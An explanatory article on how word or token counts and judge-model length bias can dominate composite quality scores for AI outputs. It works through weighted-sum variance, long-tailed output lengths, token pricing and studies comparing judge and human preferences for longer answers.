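# How length and token counts distort composite quality scores for AI outputs

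## What a composite quality score is and why counts end up in it

A composite quality score is a single number computed from several measurements of the same output. Each measurement is called a component. Evaluators use these scores to rank answers, choose between models, and decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one.

Suppose a chatbot has explained how vaccines work, and a tester wants to score the explanation on correctness, clarity and length. The tester has a list of ten facts that a good explanation should get right. The chatbot got eight, which makes 0.8. A grader gives clarity a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The text runs to 600 words. These figures cannot go straight into a sum, because the 600 would swamp everything else, so the tester first rescales them to a common range, a step known as normalisation. If a clarity grade of 1 becomes 0 and a 5 becomes 1,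 then the 4 becomes 0.75. If the tester takes 1,000 words as the top of the range for length, 600 words become 0.6. Each component then gets a nominal weight, which is simply the weight written in the formula. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 the sum is

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.745

or about 75 out of 100. A second explanation with the same correctness and the same clarity, but 1,000 words long, would score 0.825.

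The tester included length as a proxy for thoroughness, which is harder to measure. The longer output deserves the extra 0.08 if its additional 400 words cover more of the subject, but its score rises by the same amount if they are padding that adds nothing correct or useful.

A program can count the words in an output or the tests a piece of code passes, but assessing clarity takes judgement. For that, an evaluator usually writes a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and gives it to a person or to a judge model, which is a language model that grades or compares outputs. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, so evaluators tend to measure length in tokens.

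Reward model scores and win rates also reduce quality to one number. Developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will prefer, then use its score to train another model. A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to a baseline's. Neither measure has an explicit length term, but length can still affect both because the judge sees how long each answer is.

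### Three recent composites

*Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026) scored C# code that four language models wrote for 85 programming tasks, giving 340 solutions. Its composite is the plain average of five normalised components, multiplied by 100. Correctness is the share of automatic tests that a solution passes. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through the code, and nesting depth is how many layers of loops and conditions sit inside one another. The study inverts both, so that simpler and flatter code scores higher. The fourth component tracks breaches of naming conventions. The fifth is unclear, because the text describes a performance component based on running time, while the key to the formula lists a "professionalism" score based on documentation comments and checks for missing values. Either way, software measures all five components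 without a judge model. Ghalandarian and colleagues concede that equal weighting may not generalise, and they leave calibration by experts to future work.

Correctness has a nominal weight of one fifth in that formula, yet its correlation with the composite was only 0.075. The study interprets this as evidence that correct code and well-structured code are separate matters. Part of the explanation may be that the study lists only 16 failures among the 340 solutions, so correctness seldom separated one solution from another. A component's effective importance, which is how much of the score's variation depends on it, can differ greatly from its weight in the formula.

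*LAQUAL* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) combines a judged component with a counted one. Its system, LaQual, ranks apps built on language models, such as legal advisers and travel planners. For content quality, a judge model grades each app's answers from 1 to 5 against criteria that a language model has written for that kind of app. For response performance, LaQual divides the number of tokens in the answer by the seconds between the user's query and the last token, then uses a table to convert the result to points, with 5 for 25 tokens per second or more and 1 for anything under 10. The composite is 0.8 times the content score plus 0.2 times the performance score. Wang and colleagues give content more weight because extra speed generally adds less for the user than better content does. Moving from the slowest band to the fastest adds 0.8 to the composite, the same as one additional grade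 for content.

LaQual uses the token count to measure speed, but the result still depends somewhat on length because timing starts at the query. An app that waits two seconds and then writes 30 tokens per second would take four seconds to produce a 60-token answer, a rate of 15 tokens per second, and earn 3 points. A 600-token answer would take 22 seconds, a rate of about 27, and earn 5. This example follows from the definition alone and does not show that LaQual misranked any real app. Its automated scores agreed moderately well with those of 28 human evaluators, with rank correlations of 0.62 for legal apps and 0.60 for travel apps (1 would mean an identical order).

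The third example is *Fusion Steering* (Chang and Yasin, 2025), which tested a way of altering a language model's internal activations while it answers factual questions. Half of its composite score is token overlap, which measures how closely the answer's wording matches a short reference answer. The other half is a judge model's grade from 1 to 5 for correctness, completeness and relevance, divided by 5. Overlap counts matches with the reference, not length. Because the lowest grade becomes 0.2 instead of 0, the grade can change the composite by at most 0.4, while overlap can change it by up to 0.5, despite their equal weights.

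The better version of the method reached Chang and Yasin's pass mark of 0.6 on 66 of the 260 questions that the unaltered model had got wrong. Under a stricter rubric that accepted only fully correct answers, it passed on 34. Chang and Yasin wanted the composite to register partial improvement, so this gap is not a defect.

Like the vaccine example, each of these formulas has at least one component that comes from a program that counts something, though none adds length for its own sake.

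### Why designers add counts

Counts are attractive because a computer can produce them quickly. Chang and Yasin tuned two versions of their method separately for each of 260 questions, with five trials per version, or 2,600 trials in total. For the tuning they combined two measures that are quick to compute, token overlap and perplexity. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, and they used it as a proxy for fluency. They used the judge's grade only at the evaluation stage.

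Counts are also repeatable, whereas Wang and colleagues note that a judge model's grades can change with the wording of its instructions and with its sampling settings. They set the randomness to zero for that reason. Human markers also vary. Miller's survey of automatic essay marking, *Essay Assessment with Latent Semantic Analysis*, cites a correlation of 0.81 between the marks that the same person gave the same essays on two occasions.

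Length can be counted for every output because it requires only the text. Correctness tests exist only where someone has written them, token overlap needs a reference answer, and a judge needs a rubric. A designer who wants some measure of thoroughness across thousands of unrelated outputs may have few other options.

Ellis Page, an American education researcher, set out this logic in the 1960s. His Project Essay Grade, begun at the University of Connecticut in December 1964, was an attempt to mark school essays by computer. Page coined two words for the problem in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967). A "trin" is a variable of intrinsic interest to a human judge, such as the aptness of a writer's word choice. A "prox" is whatever the computer measures as an approximation or correlate of a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. In another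 example, which Miller quotes from Page's earlier work, the share of prepositions might serve as a prox for the complexity of a student's sentences, because the parsing programs of the day could not measure complexity itself well enough.

To be included, a prox had to have a suspected link with the teachers' judgements, be measurable by computer, and be feasible to program within the study. Thirty variables met these conditions, including the numbers of commas, paragraphs and words in the essay. At least four teachers had graded each of 272 essays, and Page predicted their grades from the thirty variables using multiple regression, a statistical method that finds the weights that best reproduce a target.

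Length alone correlated with the grades at 0.32, and several other variables correlated more strongly, including the spread of word lengths at 0.53. But length received the largest of the thirty weights in the regression, which weights each variable by what it contributes alongside the others. Together, the variables had a multiple correlation of 0.71 with the teachers' grades. When Page applied weights from one set of essays to 138 essays by other students, the computer's marks agreed with the teachers' about as well as the teachers' marks agreed with each other.

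That is a respectable defence of proxies, but it depends on Page having fitted his weights to human grades and checked them on fresh essays, which was not done for the three recent composites. Even in Page's work, length earned its weight by predicting the grades teachers gave, whatever their reasons, and a variable can predict a quality well without being part of it. Decades later, Education Week (1995) still gave raters' tendency to mark longer essays higher as an example of what Page's software relied on, and quoted Page's view that "the 'proxes' do a good job".

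### Tokens and price

Unlike a count of commas, a count of tokens closely tracks cost. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, with one rate for the text a customer sends in and a higher one for the text the model produces. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed a rate of $20 per million output tokens for its Claude Opus 5.5 model and gave the example of a coding session whose 15,000 output tokens cost $0.30. When a tester compares answers from one model at one rate, ranking them by output tokens gives the same order as ranking them by output cost, so a score component that rewards more tokens also rewards higher spending.

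Token counts track cost less closely between models. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists output rates of $40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol, so 1,000 tokens from Astra cost as much as 4,000 from Sol. A composite with a token component could therefore favour a wordy, cheap model over a terse, expensive one.

The score also depends on which tokens the designer counts. Many current models produce intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that these reasoning tokens are not visible through the company's API but that customers pay for them. A reply on OpenAI's community forum, under the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, gives an example in which 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. At Astra's rate that is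 roughly 13 cents, of which the answer accounts for little more than one. A component based on the words in the answer would miss most of that cost, while one based on billed output tokens would include it but would mostly measure text that no reader saw.

### Five views on the remedy

People who build and study these scores disagree about what to do with a length or token component. Some would accept it, because longer outputs often contain more of what readers want. Others would keep it but use experts or data to set the weights, so that length counts as much as the designer intended. Others would use statistics to estimate what the scores would be if the compared outputs had equal length, and rank the outputs by those estimates. Critics of the weighted sum would change the formula so that a large count cannot make up for a wrong answer. Still others think length and cost do not belong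 in a quality score, and that evaluators should report them next to it.

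## How a count with a small weight comes to control the score

A component of a composite score can change how outputs rank only if it differs from one output to the next. If every output in a batch is equally accurate, accuracy adds the same amount to every score and doesn't affect the ranking, even with a weight of 0.9. A component's effect on the ranking therefore depends on its weight, its spread, and whether it rises and falls with the other components.

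### The variance of a weighted sum

Write the composite as

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where each x is a component and each w is its nominal weight. Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation, σ, which is in the component's own units. An output's distance from the mean score is the weighted sum of its distances from the component means:

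y − mean(y) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − mean(xᵢ))

Squaring both sides and averaging over all outputs gives

Var(y) = Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ

The second sum runs over every pair of different components, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the two, ranging from −1 when they move in exactly opposite directions to 1 when they move exactly together. If no components are correlated, the second sum is zero and each component's share of the variance is wᵢ²σᵢ² divided by the total. Because the weight is squared, a component with a weight of 0.5 then contributes 6.25 times as much variance as one with a weight of 0.2 and the same spread.

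Correlated components are harder to separate, because the pair terms belong to no single component. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite scores for countries and universities, proposed a measure that works in both situations. They took it from the statistician Karl Pearson, who called it the correlation ratio in 1905:

S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y)

When outputs are grouped by length, S for length, its effective importance, is the variance of the groups' average scores divided by the variance of all the scores. The rest of the variance lies within the groups, so S is the share that would disappear on average if length did not vary. S describes comparisons among outputs that already have the same length, and does not measure how a particular output's score would change if someone made it longer.

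If the average score rises linearly with length, S equals the squared correlation between length and score. The line's slope is Cov(y, x)/Var(x), where the covariance Cov(y, x) is the correlation times both standard deviations. The variance along the line is the squared slope times Var(x), or Cov(y, x)²/Var(x), and dividing that by Var(y) gives the squared correlation. When the relation is curved, the squared correlation can understate S. For example, if a score penalized very short and very long outputs equally, its correlation with length could be zero while S remained high.

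For a weighted sum, the correlation between the score and component j is

corr(y, xⱼ) = (wⱼσⱼ + Σ wᵢσᵢρᵢⱼ) / σᵧ

with the sum running over all the other components. A component can therefore gain influence through its own weight and spread, or through its correlation with components that carry weight of their own.

Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who judges staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, each with a weight of one third. They first assume that the three are uncorrelated and that publications have a variance of 7 while the others each have a variance of 1. The score's variance is then (7 + 1 + 1)/9 = 1, and the effective importance of publications is 7/9, or 0.778. For each of the other two, Paruolo and colleagues print 1/63, or 0.016. This appears to be a slip, because their own formula gives 1/9, or 0.111, and only with that figure do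 the three shares add up to 1, as they must when components are uncorrelated. With either figure, publications dominate the score even though all three components have the same weight.

Suppose the dean notices this and standardises the components, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation so that all have a variance of 1. Suppose also that teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, while publications are uncorrelated with either. The effective importance of publications is now 0.227, against 0.657 for each of the others. Teaching therefore counts for nearly three times as much as publications, although the weights and variances are all equal.

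### An invented example

A hypothetical benchmark scores a model's answers with weights of 0.5 for accuracy, 0.3 for style and 0.2 for length. Accuracy and style each run from 0 to 1, with standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.05. The answers range from 200 to 5,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,200. The table gives the results for five versions of this score.

| Version of the score | Effective importance of accuracy | Effective importance of length | Pairs that length alone puts in the score's order |
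|---|---|---|---|
| Length in thousands of tokens | 2.7% | 96.9% | 94% |
| Length rescaled to 0–1 | 37.0% | 57.8% | 77% |
| All three components standardised | 65.8% | 10.5% | 61% |
| Standardised, and longer answers get higher marks for accuracy and style | 69.8% | 56.5% | 77% |
| The same, with length's weight set to zero | 73.5% | 34.0% | 70% |

The last column converts effective importance into the chance that length and the composite put two randomly chosen answers in the same order. If the components follow bell curves, this chance is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation between length and the score. Random ordering would agree with the composite 50% of the time. Only the version with raw token counts shows dominance, meaning that ranking by one component nearly reproduces the ranking by the composite. At 77% agreement, length has a strong influence, but it still orders almost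 a quarter of the pairs differently from the composite.

### Scale

In the version with raw token counts, a difference of one standard deviation changes the score by 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for accuracy, 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 for style and 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 for length. The squares are 0.0016, 0.000225 and 0.0576, and length accounts for 96.9% of their sum. An answer that is one standard deviation less accurate than another can match its score by being 200 tokens longer.

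The weight of 0.2 has no meaning without specified units. If the designer had entered length in millions of tokens, its standard deviation would have been 0.0012 and its share of the variance about 0.003%. *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo, describes weights in a sum as rates of exchange. The ratio of two weights gives how much of one component offsets a one-unit loss in the other, but not how often outputs differ by that much.

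Min-max normalisation removes the dependence on units by rescaling length so that the shortest answer gets 0 and the longest gets 1. The 4,800 tokens between them become a range of 1, and one standard deviation becomes 0.25. That adds 0.05 to the score, still more than the 0.04 that accuracy adds. Length accounts for 57.8% of the variance because the answers are spread over most of the length scale but bunched in a small part of the accuracy scale. A judge model that gave almost every answer a 4 out of 5 would cause the same bunching. Equal ranges do not give equal variances, and Saltelli and colleagues warn that a component with a small variance can have almost no influence unless it has nearly all the weight.

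In real data, accuracy can have no effect on how a composite score ranks outputs. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition, once each, and it solved all of them. The median call cost 10.5 cents and the most expensive cost $1.99. Moon did not compute a composite score, but any weighted sum of correctness and output tokens would have ranked these 30 calls entirely by tokens, even with a weight of 0.99 on correctness, because correctness never varied. Benchmarks may get closer to this as models improve and most answers become correct.

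In the C# benchmark from the previous section, the correlation between correctness and the composite was only 0.075, even though the composite had no length component. If the relation is roughly linear, correctness had an effective importance of about half of one per cent.

Standardising all three components in the invented benchmark gives each a spread of 1, so only their weights differ. The squared weights are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and length's share is 0.04/0.38, or 10.5%. This is lower than the 20% a reader of the formula might expect, because squaring increases the largest weight's share.

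### Long tails

Both kinds of rescaling work less well when a few outputs are far longer than the rest, which is common with token counts. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had two small open models answer the same prompts repeatedly under fixed settings. For the six prompts they present as representative, the longest answer was two to four times the median length. These were older models writing ordinary answers, and other uses produce even longer outputs relative to the median. In the logs of coding agents (models that write and run code over many steps) analysed in *TraceLab* (2026), the median step produced about 250 output tokens with Claude and 184 with OpenAI's Codex, while the longest one per cent ran to thousands. *FineServe* (2026), which describes requests to deployed models, also reports that very long outputs remain too common to ignore.

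Token use on whole tasks also varies. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times each on 500 software repair tasks. For the same model and task, the most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Averages across tasks also had a long upper tail.

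A language model stops writing when it produces an end marker, so the length of an output depends on how likely that marker is at each step. If this probability were the same in every run, very long outputs would become exponentially rare. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) assumes that the probability, p, varies between runs and is sometimes close to zero, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) for small p. Under that assumption, the share of outputs longer than n tokens falls more slowly, roughly as n^(−α). With α = 2, doubling the length cuts the share to a quarter. When α is 2 or less, the theoretical variance is infinite, and the sample standard deviation does not settle on a fixed value as more outputs are added. Real systems limit output length, so their variance is finite, but it may still depend heavily on a few long runs.

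Suppose the invented benchmark has 99 answers like those above, averaging 2,600 tokens, and one answer of 48,200 tokens from a model that got stuck in a loop. Under min-max normalisation, the range is now ten times as wide, so the standard deviation of normalised length among the 99 ordinary answers shrinks from 0.25 to 0.025. Length's share of the variance in their scores drops from 57.8% to 1.4%, so their ranking, which had depended mostly on length, now depends almost entirely on accuracy.

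If the long answer has average accuracy and style, it scores 0.19 above the average ordinary answer and would probably rank first. An ordinary answer would need 0.38 more accuracy than average, or nearly five standard deviations, to gain the same advantage.

Standardising does not solve this. Length still has an effective importance of 10.5% across the whole batch, but about 94% of the variance in length comes from one answer. That answer is almost ten standard deviations longer than average, which raises its score as much as being 3.9 standard deviations more accurate would. Among the other 99 answers, length accounts for less than 1% of the variance in scores. Paruolo and colleagues also expect standardisation to work poorly for skewed or long-tailed data, and note that its results are hard to compare between editions of a ranking if the means and variances change.

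### Length inside the other components

So far accuracy and style have been unrelated to length. Suppose now that, with all components standardised, longer answers tend to get higher marks, with a correlation of 0.5 between length and accuracy and 0.3 between length and style. Accuracy and style remain uncorrelated with each other. The variance of the score rises from 0.38 to

0.38 + 2(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.516

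and the covariance of length with the score is

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.54

Squaring 0.54 and dividing by 0.516 gives length an effective importance of 0.565, more than five times what it was before, although neither the weights nor the spreads have changed. The length term contributes 0.20 of the 0.54, accuracy 0.25 and style 0.09. Accuracy's effective importance is 0.698 and style's is 0.251, so the three add up to about 1.5. The total exceeds 1 because the components are correlated, and holding one fixed would remove some of the same variance as holding another fixed.

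If the designer deletes the length term and leaves the other weights alone, the score's variance becomes 0.34. The covariance of length with the score is also 0.34, so the effective importance of length is 0.34²/0.34, or 0.34. Length now matters more than three times as much with no weight as it did with a weight of 0.2 when the other components were uncorrelated with length.

Real composites have the same property. The 2009 edition of the United Nations' Human Development Index gave a third of the weight each to life expectancy and income, two ninths to adult literacy and one ninth to school enrolment. Across 142 countries, Paruolo and colleagues found effective importances of about 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.84 for income, 0.78 for literacy and 0.81 for enrolment. Enrolment had a third of life expectancy's weight but mattered about as much, because correlations between the four components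 ranged from 0.70 to 0.81. When components are this closely correlated, the weights are "little more than cosmetic", but no single component controls the ranking either, since any of the four would rank countries in much the same way.

In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* university ranking, a survey of employers had a nominal weight of 10%. Saltelli and colleagues put its effective importance at 24%, after rescaling the effective importances to add up to 100%. The ratio of teaching staff to students had a nominal weight of 20% but an effective importance of only 9%.

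Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, show with simulated data that whether weights have their intended effect depends on the pattern of correlations among the components. They gave two of five standardised components twice the weight of the others, which should make their squared correlations with the composite four times as large. This held when all the components were about equally correlated with one another, but not when some pairs were much more closely correlated than others. Beauducel and Kock trace attempts to correct for this problem back to 1938.

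Correlation can also cancel a component's influence. If longer answers in the invented benchmark tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.4, and style were unrelated to length, the covariance of length with the score would be 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0. Length would have no effective importance despite its weight of 0.2. Paruolo and colleagues also studied the Sustainable Society Index, a composite in which two components each have a nominal weight of 2/7, but one accounts for about two thirds of the variance and the other for less than a tenth. They attribute the gap to negative correlations between components.

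An older measure, effective weight, handles correlation differently. In the late 1960s, the psychometricians Stanley and Wang defined a component's effective weight as the covariance between its weighted value and the score, divided by the score's variance. Effective weights always add up to 1. In the invented benchmark with correlated components, they are 0.58 for accuracy, 0.21 for style and 0.21 for length. If the designer deletes the length term, length's effective weight becomes zero. Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, so they are not true shares of the variance. The zero is a more practical problem for someone checking whether length still influences the score, because it reflects only the formula and not the effect of length on the marks for accuracy and style.

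Effective importance does not show why length and the score move together. A figure of 0.34 could arise because the judge rewards padding, because fuller answers really are more accurate, or because the easier questions happened to call for longer answers. A designer would want to remove the influence of length in the first case but might well keep it in the second. How strongly judges favour length has to be measured.

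### From tokens to cost

The match between tokens and cost at a single price carries over to effective importance. Let T be the number of output tokens, p the price of each and f any fixed charge, so that the cost is f + pT. Then

corr(y, f + pT) = p Cov(y, T) / (σᵧ × pσ_T) = corr(y, T)

Neither the price per token nor the fixed charge affects the correlation, so the score's squared correlation with cost equals its squared correlation with tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, a standard deviation of 1,200 tokens corresponds to 2.4 cents, and the raw-count version of the invented score would share 96.9% of its variance with cost. The version with correlated components and no length term would still share 34%. Under any price list where more tokens always cost more, Pearson's correlation ratio for the score is also the same for cost as for tokens, because grouping outputs by cost produces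 the same groups as grouping them by tokens.

The equality fails when the price varies between outputs. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists prices in September 2026 that run from $0.50 per million output tokens for Grok-4.1-Fast to $60 for OpenAI's o1, a 120-fold difference. Cost is price times tokens, so the logarithm of cost is the logarithm of price plus the logarithm of tokens. If price and token count are unrelated, the squared correlation between log tokens and log cost is

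Var(log T) / (Var(log T) + Var(log p))

When prices vary as much as lengths do, this is one half. If the cheaper models also tended to write more, it would be lower.

Models also divide text into tokens differently, so *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) warns against comparing raw token counts between Claude and GPT models. In its tests, GPT-4o used about five times as many tokens per run as Claude, but their costs differed only 2.25-fold. List price doesn't reliably predict the cost of a task either. Moon cites earlier research in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons, largely because the models differed in how much they reasoned before answering.

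If a score counts only the visible answer, hidden reasoning can make that count a poor guide to the number of tokens billed, even within one model. In preliminary tests, Moon found that Anthropic's Sonnet, set to low effort, answered two competition problems from 2025 using about 10 billed output tokens each. On the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition, it used 755 and 1,627, at least 75 times as many, although the visible reply was still just a short final answer. Moon suspects that the model had seen the older problems in training.

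For agents, most of the cost may come from input. An agent resends its growing history to the model at every step. Providers store, or cache, the parts they have already processed and charge less for reading them again. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) distinguishes fresh input, input written to the cache, input read from the cache, and output, all billed at different rates. In a case study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues found that cache reads made up the largest share of both tokens and cost at every stage of the work.

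Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, use a simpler formula with three kinds of token:

cost = U + cC + pO

Here U is fresh input, C is cached input and O is output. The multipliers c and p are the prices of cached input and of output, relative to fresh input. In the cited price lists, c ranges from 0.025 to 0.1 and p from 5 to 6. An output token therefore costs at least 50 times as much as a cached one, and two runs with the same total number of tokens can cost very different amounts.

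A run with fewer tokens can even cost more. Deleting part of an agent's history changes the cached text, so the provider has to process everything after that point again at full price. In an example from Yang and colleagues, deleting 1,000 tokens that are followed by another 5,000 costs 4,500 units once and saves 100 units on each later request when c is 0.1, so the deletion pays for itself only after 45 requests. In their experiments with two models, hiding all but the latest ten command outputs cut costs by 19% and 25% when cached input had no discount, but raised them by 116% and 87% when cached input cost a tenth of the normal price. A composite that rewards low token totals in order to reward thrift could therefore favour the more expensive runs.

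Tokens can still be a good guide to cost in a stable setting. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) examined five weeks of coding-agent use by engineers at the software company JetBrains. Ranking the engineers by tokens gave almost the same order as ranking them by the credits the company charged for use, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though they used several models and the typical call sent about 400 times as many tokens as it received. The engineer at the 90th percentile used 71 times as many tokens as the one at the 10th. When volume varies that much, differences in price are unlikely to change the order. They could change it much more easily in a comparison of individual answers of similar length.

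## Whether longer outputs deserve higher scores

Longer outputs are often better than shorter ones, and when they are, a high effective importance for length is not a fault. An explanation of vaccines that covers both the immune response and side effects needs more words than one that leaves out the side effects. A reader can skip an unwanted paragraph but can't recover one that the answer omitted. On this view, length should influence a score, whether the score counts it directly or longer answers earn higher marks on the other criteria.

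Rubrics often reward coverage explicitly. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a judge model that grades research answers on factual accuracy, citation accuracy, completeness, source quality and sensible use of tools. Completeness means covering every aspect the user asked about. An answer that ignores one part of a four-part question should lose points, and it will probably also be shorter.

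People also tend to choose longer answers. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. After an adjustment for ties, annotators preferred the longer answer for overall quality in 67.8% of comparisons. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 wrote all the answers. Compared with its ordinary answers, people preferred its concise ones in only 10.8% of comparisons and its detailed ones in 61.6%.

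The argument also applies to tokens that no reader sees. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent divides a question among other agents that search in parallel. The system outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, and Anthropic says such systems work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. If more searching finds more answers, an evaluator can treat the token count as some evidence of correctness before anyone has checked the result.

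On this view, removing length from a score is a mistake because it takes away credit for real content and work. The view includes two claims that can be tested with evidence. One is that judges reward length for the same reasons people do, and the other is that outputs with more tokens are more often correct.

### What a longer answer adds

Hu and colleagues tried to separate the legitimate effect of length from everything else that makes an answer win. They write the quality of an answer z to an instruction x, as an evaluator e sees it, as

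Q(z|x) ∝ D(z|x) + H(z|x)

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator will accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. H is information mass, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly the amount of content in the answer that the instruction did not already determine. An answer wins when its Q is higher than the baseline's, and length matters mainly because longer answers tend to have a higher H.

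The formula is an assumption, so Hu and colleagues tested it by changing one part while keeping the other as steady as they could. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, in several ways. GPT-4 also judged each version against its own ordinary answer, so a win rate of 50% means the change made no difference.

The desirability experiment compared a model's ordinary answers with answers it gave when told to be biased, inconsistent, illogical or toxic, or to include broad, unrelated details. Information mass was kept close to that of the ordinary answers, and all of these versions won far less than half the time. Answers written under instructions to be relevant or logical won more than half the time. Another version repeated the ordinary answer three times, which added no information, and the judge preferred the single copy.

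In the information experiment, they asked for concise or detailed answers and set no conditions on desirability. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones, which had more information mass, won 65.8%.

A word count is a poorer measure than a judge here because GPT-4 marked the repeated answer down, whereas a program that counts words would score it higher.

The human results support giving longer answers higher scores more than the study's title suggests. Detailed answers had a higher win rate than concise ones by 50.8 percentage points when people judged and 49.9 when GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 valued detail about as much as people did. Ten reward models also scored the detailed answers above the ordinary ones and the ordinary ones above the concise ones. Hu and colleagues interpret this as length bias in the reward models, but people ranked the answers in the same order.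 A regression-based correction for length raised the concise answers' win rate from 16.0% to 35.2%, much further from the human figure of 10.8%.

But a preference for detail also makes a model's rank depend on how much it writes by default. Hu and colleagues wrote a short prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, and tested it on six sets of instructions. It raised GPT-3.5's average win rate from 13.9% to 37.4%, enough to overtake Qwen1.5 72B, a stronger model that had not received the prompt. People also liked the fuller answers, at least when GPT-4 wrote them, so the gain was real. But it came from three or four sentences of instructions, and a reader of the leaderboard would probably have credited it to the model.

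To compare answers without this effect, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five 200-word bands, up to 1,000 words, and matched each answer with a reference from its own band. Among human judges, the win rate rose to 29.6% for the concise answers and fell to 56.0% for the detailed ones, roughly halving the gap. Length may still explain part of the remaining gap, because two answers in the band from 0 to 200 words can differ greatly in length. When they applied the same method to a family of models before and after training on preference data, most of the improvement remained, with 7.0 of 8.3 points for the largest model and 3.2 of 4.7 for the smallest.

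A matched comparison measures how good an answer is for its length. Someone who will receive only one answer may care more about which is better at its actual length, and the unmatched human verdicts are the right guide to that. Neither comparison establishes that an answer is correct, because desirability is the evaluator's willingness to accept an answer, and entropy counts false or irrelevant content along with the rest. The split between desirability and entropy is therefore more useful for explaining which answers win than for deciding which ones deserve to.

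### Judges and people on the same pairs

Hu and colleagues had a single model write answers of deliberately varied length. PRIMEAPE tests the more usual situation, in which the answers come from different models and their length isn't controlled. Five models answered each instruction, and a human annotator compared the answers in pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judge models then compared the same pairs, once in each order.

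Averaged over criteria and languages, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people chose it in 60.2%. Both figures would be close to 50% if length made no difference, so the judges favoured longer answers by 14.9 points and people by 10.2. A preference as strong as people's would therefore account for about two thirds of the judges' preference. The rest varies widely between judges. In the table, agreement with people is the macro-F1 score, which averages how well a judge reproduces each of the three possible verdicts (one answer, the other, or a tie) on a scale from 0 to 100.

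| Judge | Preference for the longer answer beyond that of people, in points | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +11.3 | 34.8 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | +9.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +8.9 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +6.8 | 45.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +6.6 | 44.3 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | +6.2 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5 | +3.7 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.8 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.2 | 46.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | +1.8 | 24.2 |
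| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | 25.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | −2.0 | 21.5 |

The two small models at the bottom favour longer answers slightly less than people do, but probably not because they judge better. Qwen2.5-7B chose whichever answer came first, in both orders, in 45.7% of its decisions. A judge that does this picks the longer answer once and the shorter answer once, which pulls its average towards 50%, below the human 60.2%. Both models and LLaMA-3.1-8B also often failed to give a usable verdict. Without these three, the average excess rises from 4.7 points to 6.5.

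Among the other nine judges, the three that agree best with people also have the smallest excess preference for length. This is partly true by definition, since a judge that reproduced every human verdict would have no excess. The pattern still suggests that the choice of judge matters, and that the problem may shrink as judges improve. All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, so these gaps may differ in size for judges released in 2026.

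The excess also depends on how much the two answers differ in length. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the lengths were within 25% of each other and +9.1 when one answer was at least twice as long. The excess was 1.4 points for relevance and 6.5 for naturalness, so a composite that includes a judged naturalness score may reward unwanted length more than one that includes a judged relevance score.

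The preference for longer answers also varied by language. In Hindi, annotators preferred the longer answer 77.0% of the time across all criteria, more often than the average judge did. In English, annotators preferred it only 53.9% of the time. The average judge exceeded that rate by 7.5 points, although GPT-5 was 4.4 points below it. The instructions and the models that wrote the answers also differed between languages, so language itself may not explain these differences. Even so, the differences make any fixed reward for length hard to defend as a summary of what people want.

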